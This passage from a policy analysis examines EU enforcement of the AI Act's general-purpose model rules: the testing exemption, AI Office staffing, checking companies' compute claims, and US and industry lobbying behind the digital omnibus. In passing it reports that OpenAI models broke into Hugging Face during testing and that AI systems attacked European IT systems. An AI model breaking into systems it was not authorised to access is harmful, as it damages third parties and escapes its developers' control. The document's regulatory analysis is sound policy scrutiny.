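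This reading would let the Commission pursue a case without regulating the tests directly. The Commission has asked how OpenAI and Anthropic changed their practices after the incidents, which fits this reading because the answers would show whether the companies' assessments of their released models are up to date.

The exemption also may not apply to every model involved. It covers only testing before release, and Stan described one of the two OpenAI models, Sol, as the company's flagship. If OpenAI was already offering Sol in the EU during the test, it could not easily claim the exemption. An unreleased version of a released model might also fall outside the exemption, because the Commission treats versions from one pre-training run as the same model.

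OpenAI could also argue that the Commission cannot fine it for anything it did in July, because the Commission's power to fine providers began only after the break-in at Hugging Face. This argument would not protect it if a failure continued into August, for example if it kept selling a model with an outdated risk assessment.

The Commission has time to work this out, because it can impose a fine up to five years after a breach ends. Each request for information restarts the five years, up to a total of ten. If the companies challenged a fine, the EU's Court of Justice would have to decide how far the exemption reaches.

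The companies still have a reason to answer the Commission's questions, since it can fine a company just for refusing a request for information (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Article 91 requires the requested information to be "necessary" for assessing compliance, and a company could object that information about exempt testing is not. But refusing on that ground would be risky, because no court has ruled on the question.

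### Does the AI Office have enough staff?

The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff in July 2026, according to Stan. Earlier that year, 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. The 36 and the 40 may be largely the same people.

Whether this is enough staff depends on their workload. The code's drafters expected only five to 15 companies to have systemic-risk duties, which would leave at least two members of the evaluation unit for each company. But Bertuzzi reported in April that tens of models would probably cross the compute threshold within months. With 30 such models, the unit would have about one person per model to read safety frameworks, model reports and incident reports, and to run any evaluations. The omnibus has since given the AI Office many AI systems to supervise as well.

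According to Christoph, the policy organisation Pour Demain found the planned staff and budget inadequate and recommended having at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030. That would be four times the number who were working on AI safety.

Outside experts can make up part of the shortfall. The European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel* page lists the panel's 60 members, including Yoshua Bengio, one of the chairs who led the drafting of the code. The Commission called a special meeting of the panel on 9 October to discuss loss-of-control incidents, how well people can monitor models, and AI systems that improve themselves. The Commission can appoint panel members as evaluators without a public call.

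Independence requirements will limit whom the Commission can appoint as evaluators. It must consider any contracts candidates had with AI companies in at least the previous 12 months, though such contracts do not automatically disqualify them. Only a few people can test the most advanced models, and the most experienced often gained their experience by working for the companies that develop them.

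The Commission has taken some steps to strengthen its team. Its *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) announced that Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, would be the AI Office's lead scientific adviser and support its work on testing models. The headline of Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* also mentioned more staff, and Agence Europe reported that the EU's cybersecurity agency supports the Commission's own cybersecurity unit. Anthropic had offered the agency access to Mythos, a model with advanced hacking abilities.

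### Is enforcement too slow?

In early October, critics including a political ally of Ursula von der Leyen questioned the pace and resourcing of the Commission's enforcement, according to Uuk. Around the same time, Virkkunen said in a conference speech about US resistance to international AI rules that the EU would keep enforcing its own rules. She also called for closer cooperation among national AI safety organisations.

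In November, three policy organisations, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, sent an open letter to the EU's heads of government. Two members of the European Parliament, Reinier van Lanschot and Lukas Sieper, joined them, as did researchers including Stuart Russell. They argued that the risks had changed sharply in 2026 because the latest models had acquired dangerous hacking abilities and AI systems had attacked European IT systems. They wanted the Commission to follow its requests for information with the full range of its powers, from evaluations to fines and removing models from the market. They also asked the EU to support Canada's proposal for an international Technology Stability Board for AI.

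The Commission has not been slow by the standards of similar laws. Christoph pointed to the Digital Services Act, under which the Commission opened its first proceedings against a large platform, X, within months but imposed no fines in the first year. If it opens proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic by January 2027, that will be about five months after its powers began. It also had to give the companies time to reply, and it may evaluate a model to check compliance only if their replies are insufficient.

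The signatories have a better case on evaluations. The Commission can test a systemic-risk model to investigate the risk without waiting for the provider's replies, and a break-in by a company's own models is a strong reason to do so. The Commission has not said why it has not used this power. Possible explanations include a shortage of staff and uncertainty about the testing exemption.

### Can the AI Office check what companies report?

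The open letter's other main complaint was that the Act's strictest duties rely on companies' own declarations. This is largely true, since a company estimates its own training compute, sets its own risk limits and writes the report explaining why its model is safe.

Reported training compute, for example, is hard to check. Suppose a company trains a model with 200 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens. By the Commission's approximation (6 × parameters × tokens), that takes 1.2×10^25 FLOP, which is above the 10^25 threshold. If the company reports only half the tokens, the estimate falls to 6×10^24 and the model appears to be exempt from the systemic-risk rules. The AI Office could count the parameters if it obtained the model, but to check the number of tokens it would need training logs or records of chip use.

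The letter's signatories therefore asked the EU to build the capacity to verify companies' claims about compute and test results. The law already gives the Commission much of the authority it needs. The Commission can request any information necessary to assess compliance, rerun a company's tests with full access to the model, and fine a company for misleading answers. But the threat of a fine deters false answers only if the AI Office has a realistic chance of detecting them, which requires staff who can check.

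The AI Office can also get reports from people with first-hand evidence. In August it opened a confidential whistleblower tool for people who work with providers of AI models or systems, and a separate channel for companies that build on someone else's model. The public complaint tool covers only AI systems, so ordinary users cannot use it to report problems with general-purpose models.

The whistleblower tool partly meets the code drafters' request for an anonymous reporting channel. Employees can now use it to report, for example, that a company has understated its compute. But the EU's whistleblower directive may not protect employees in the United States, and the final code no longer commits signatories not to retaliate.

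## How far did the pressure cause the changes?

The EU did not delay its rules for general-purpose models. It would probably have delayed the duties for high-risk AI systems even without American pressure, because the standards were late and European companies and governments wanted more time. Companies' influence is easier to see in smaller changes, some of which the Parliament and the Council reversed.

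| Group | Demand on general-purpose models | Demand on high-risk systems | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| US government | Pause the Act, or at least fix the code | Nothing specific, though a pause would have covered them | No pause; the final code was looser on some points and stricter on others |
| US companies | A lighter code; some also wanted a pause | A delay until at least 12 months after standards or guidance | A lighter code in several places; no delay for models; a fixed delay for high-risk systems |
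| European industry | A two-year delay | A two-year delay and simpler duties | No delay for models; 12 to 16 months for high-risk systems, with some simplification |
| Member states | Poland: a delay only if the code was late; Czech Republic: two years, by one account | From a few months without fines (Poland) to two years (Czech Republic) | No delay for models; four months more for sensitive uses than France and Germany wanted |

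Companies and several governments all wanted more time for high-risk systems, so the delay alone does not reveal whose request counted.

### Lobbying budgets and meetings

The technology industry spends about €151 million a year on lobbying the EU, up from €113 million in 2023, according to *How Big Tech shaped the EU's roll-back of digital rights* (Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, 2026). *Big Tech spending on Brussels lobbying hits record high, report claims* (Kroet, 2025) reports that Meta spends the most, at €10 million. AI was the most lobbied topic in the first half of 2025, according to *Big Tech has allocated 151 million euros to undermine EU legislation* (Marinescu, 2025), and large technology companies had 146 meetings with the Commission and 232 with members of the Parliament in those six months, or about three every working day.

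These figures show how much effort companies put into lobbying, but they are weak evidence that it shaped the omnibus. Companies declare their own budgets, which cover all their EU lobbying. Budgets are also rising outside the tech industry. LobbyControl's *Lobby League 2026* (2026) lists increases of at least €1 million for Amazon and Google, but also for the drugmaker Novo Nordisk and a French banking association.

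The records of whom the Commission consulted are more useful. In September 2025 its digital department held five "reality checks" on the digital omnibus, workshops where people who apply the rules describe their problems. On 16 October Bram Vranken of Corporate Europe Observatory asked for the names of the organisations that attended. According to Vranken's published correspondence, the Commission extended its deadline to reply to 27 November, eight days after it published the proposal. The public therefore could not see the list of attendees while the Commission was still writing the proposal.

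Corporate Europe Observatory later examined 22 "reality check" workshops from across the Commission's simplification programme. On average, 79% of participants came from business, and eight workshops had no civil society participants, according to The Good Lobby's *How do corporate lobby groups shape the EU agenda* (2026). Valdis Dombrovskis, the commissioner in charge of simplification, held 182 of his 184 meetings in 2025 with business.

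The Commission also heard from others. Its *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025) reports 718 responses to three public consultations in the spring and 513 to a call for evidence in the autumn. But companies clearly had better in-person access to officials. Attendance records cannot show what companies said in meetings, whether officials already agreed with them, or whether the companies were American or European.

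### Requests that match the law

Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl also compared the Commission's proposals with the industry's requests. Of the eight changes they examined, seven closely matched what large technology companies or their associations wanted, according to The Good Lobby's *What if the Digital Omnibus was written by the industry* (2026). Five of the eight concerned data protection and online privacy law. The other three concerned the AI Act, and the Parliament and the Council treated them differently.

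| Subject | Industry request | Commission's proposal | Adopted law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of high-risk duties | At least 12 months after the standards | Six or 12 months after a Commission decision, with latest dates | Fixed at the latest dates |
| Registering systems that a company considers not high-risk | Abolish | Abolish | Kept, with slightly less information |
| Using sensitive data to correct bias | Allow for all AI systems and models | Allow where "necessary and proportionate" | Allow where "strictly necessary" |

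The registration change is the best evidence of company influence on the proposal. Late standards do not explain it, and Dot Europe, an association whose members include large American technology companies, had asked for almost exactly the exemption that the Commission proposed. But the European Commission's *Digital Omnibus* (2025), a set of slides for national governments, described registration as an unjustified burden for systems that are not high-risk, so the Commission may have proposed the exemption without being influenced by the companies.

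The comparison also has a weakness, because the two groups started with changes that the Commission had proposed and looked for companies that wanted them. A full test would also count the requests that the Commission rejected. DIGITALEUROPE, a trade association that includes the large American companies, wanted to abolish the registration of AI systems altogether, and Meta wanted to pause the implementation and enforcement of the whole Act, but neither succeeded.

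Companies also lobbied the Parliament, but they had less success with these changes there. Meta had met far-right members 38 times since the 2024 elections, compared with once in the previous term, and the omnibus was a priority in those meetings, according to Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl. In March 2026 the Parliament's committees nevertheless voted 101 to 9 for a report that replaced the Commission's flexible start date with fixed ones, and the final deal reversed or narrowed the other two changes in the table, according to PPC Land (2026).

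European manufacturers did better. Lawmakers loosened the rules for machinery more than the Commission had proposed, though industry associations still wanted more changes for industrial AI, according to Table.Media's *Trilogue outcome on the AI Omnibus* (2026).

### Did the US threats change the proposal?

The clearest evidence of American influence is an anonymous senior EU official's statement to the Financial Times in early November 2025 that Brussels was "engaging" with Washington about possible changes to its digital laws, including the AI Act. Officials were also wary of provoking the White House into retaliation, according to the report, which The Irish Times also published as *EU set to water down landmark AI Act after pressure from big tech* (2025). The two governments therefore probably discussed the changes, but the report does not show what the Americans asked for or whether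 the Commission altered its draft as a result.

The timing is inconclusive. The idea of a delay was public by late May 2025, before the July trade deal and Trump's tariff threat in August, so neither could have prompted it. The February memorandum and the April letter came earlier, so they may have contributed. *EU's Virkkunen doesn't 'rule out' postponing parts of the AI Act* (Bertuzzi, 2025) cites both late standards and growing US pressure as background to the ministers' discussion of a delay in June.

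Lutnick's offer on steel tariffs came five days after the proposal, so it could not have caused it. *Thrown under the omnibus*, a commentary from the European foreign policy think tank ECFR, said he was not satisfied with the omnibus and wanted the EU to weaken the DMA and the DSA. It argued that Brussels had tried to appease Washington and failed. Washington was clearly not appeased, but that does not prove Brussels was trying to appease it, since a simplification plan made for European reasons would have met the same response.

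Officials consistently denied that the US had shaped the proposal. Asked about American pressure on 7 November, Thomas Regnier said the Commission was hearing concerns "from the industry and from our member states" and that it was not for a third country to decide, according to Bloomberg Law's *EU Commission Could Address AI Act Concerns in Nov. 19 Package* (2025). Digital Watch's *EU refuses to soften tech laws for Trump trade deal* reported that Virkkunen had earlier ruled out changing the EU's digital rules to get a trade deal.

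At a hearing on 26 January 2026, Michael McNamara, a member of the European Parliament, said that many of the changes matched requests from large American companies, and asked whether those requests had also prompted some governments to call for a delay. Renate Nikolay, a senior Commission official, answered that the Commission had listened to European businesses and acted on Draghi's report. Andrews reports in *European Parliament LIBE hearing tackles Digital Omnibus skepticism* that the Spanish member Juan Fernando López Aguilar wanted to see the Commission's internal communications, because only those could show that its reasoning was its own.

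His request was sensible, since a public denial is weak evidence on its own. In late October the Commission still said it was not considering a pause, and three weeks later it proposed delaying the high-risk duties by more than a year. But no published document contradicts the denials about the US.

### What the Ombudsman found

The European Ombudsman's *Decision on the European Commission's compliance with its 'Better Regulation' rules* (2026) found that shortcomings in how the Commission prepared three other proposals, on corporate sustainability, migrant smuggling and farm policy, together amounted to maladministration. The Commission had called the proposals urgent and skipped impact assessments. In the sustainability case, it gave its own departments less than 24 hours, over a weekend, to comment. The Commission agreed to record and explain such exemptions in future, but maintained that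 it had good reasons to act urgently.

None of the three cases concerned the digital omnibus, so the decision is not a finding against it. The Commission also gave a different reason for skipping the impact assessment this time, that the changes were technical. Some of the criticism still applies, though. The Jacques Delors Centre's *The EU's Digital and AI Omnibus* objected that the Commission had presented substantive changes as technical without properly assessing their effects.

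An impact assessment would also have recorded the reasons for the length of the delay, which would have made it easier to tell whether the Commission had followed the evidence or the most insistent requests. The Ombudsman examined procedure and did not investigate whether lobbying had changed the content of any proposal.

### Reasons for a delay inside the EU

Late standards explain the delay and much of its length. In November 2025 Virkkunen argued that standards "need to be ready one year before the next phase" (Kroet, 2025, *EU tech chief eyes AI Act amendments to create legal certainty*). As of March 2026, the standards were due in the last quarter of that year (*Regulating AI Agents*, 2026). The new date for sensitive uses, 2 December 2027, falls in the same quarter a year later.

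DIGITALEUROPE had also asked for 12 months after the standards, so the date fits the lobbying explanation. But the Commission would have arrived at about the same date if it had heard from no lobbyists and only applied Virkkunen's rule.

National governments were late as well. MLex's *AI Act's enforcement is behind schedule, European Digital SME Alliance says* (2025) reported that in October 2025 many had not yet named the authorities that would enforce the Act. A company could therefore have faced high-risk duties in a country that had no authority to supervise compliance.

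The Commission had a practical problem to solve, but delaying the rules was still a political choice. AlgorithmWatch argued in *The AI Omnibus* that the Commission should have supported the Act with guidance, resources and timely standards instead of reopening it. In September 2025, Teresa Ribera, the competition commissioner, had also opposed stopping the clock, according to CADE's *European competition chief says she does not support 'stop-the-clock' moves*.

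The Commission's competitiveness programme made that choice more likely. Draghi published his report in September 2024, before Trump's re-election. According to ECFR, von der Leyen then told her commissioners to cut companies' administrative burden by at least a quarter, with a target of 35% for smaller ones. The digital omnibus was the seventh in a series of packages on subjects including farming and sustainability. The Commission would almost certainly have proposed some simplification of digital law whatever the US did.

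The Commission still faced lobbying from European companies, which were among the programme's strongest supporters. BusinessEurope's *Digital Omnibus proposals* (2025) welcomed the package as an answer to their "long-standing demands" and denied that it was about "yielding to external pressure". American and European lobbying are hard to separate when the same associations represent companies from both places.

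Companies also made requests through governments. In August 2025 Google asked the German government to support new limits on people's right to obtain their personal data, and a German position paper also called for limits. This concerned data protection law, but it shows why McNamara's question was reasonable. Private contacts between companies and governments are only partly documented, so the governments' own doubts cannot be fully separated from the companies' influence.

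### Why the general-purpose duties held

The EU postponed the high-risk rules, which worried European manufacturers, banks and employers. If American pressure had been the main cause of the changes, the duties for general-purpose models should have changed first, because they affect American companies most and were the only part of the Act that the US government had criticised in detail. The decision to postpone the high-risk rules instead is the best evidence that European interests counted for more, although American companies also benefit from that delay.

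The small number of providers helps explain the difference. Only about five to 15 companies were likely to have systemic-risk duties, and few of them are European. High-risk duties affect companies in every member state, so every government had a reason to listen. The model providers include some of the biggest lobbyists in Brussels, but they lacked European allies who needed the same thing.

The finished code also mattered because it removed the main argument for a delay. This explains why Draghi and others left general-purpose models out of their demands after August 2025, but it does not explain the Commission's original position. Table.Media's *Commission on the AI Act* (2025) reports that in late May, when the code was already overdue, the general-purpose rules were still due to start on time, although a Commission spokesperson said all options were open for the Act.

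The Commission may have been firmer about these rules because it had more control over them. It had appointed the code's drafters, and the Act let it adopt common rules itself if the code failed. By contrast, the Commission depended on outside committees for the high-risk standards and on national governments for the authorities. This explanation is an inference from the record, and the Commission never gave it as a reason.

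Most large providers had signed the code by 1 August 2025, and a delay after that would mainly have helped companies that refused to sign, such as Meta. But the signatories may have signed because the Commission had already ruled out a pause. The AI Office's leniency until August 2026 also gave them much of what they could have gained from a short delay.

The fact that the duties already applied is a weaker explanation. The omnibus softened companies' duty to train their staff in AI, which had applied since February 2025. The Commission's power to fine model providers was not due to begin until the same day as the first high-risk duties. The EU chose not to postpone that power, although doing so would not have suspended any duty in force.

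Growing concern about the most capable models cannot explain the November 2025 proposal, because the most alarming events came later. The Council approved the final law on 29 June 2026, before OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July.

Model providers had also already won concessions in the code itself, mostly before the US letter, so these are better evidence of the companies' influence than of the US government's. Critics blamed the concessions on unequal access to the drafting, but the Commission replied that all participants had "the same opportunity to engage", according to Kroet. A provider with a more flexible code and a year without fines had less reason to fight for a later start.
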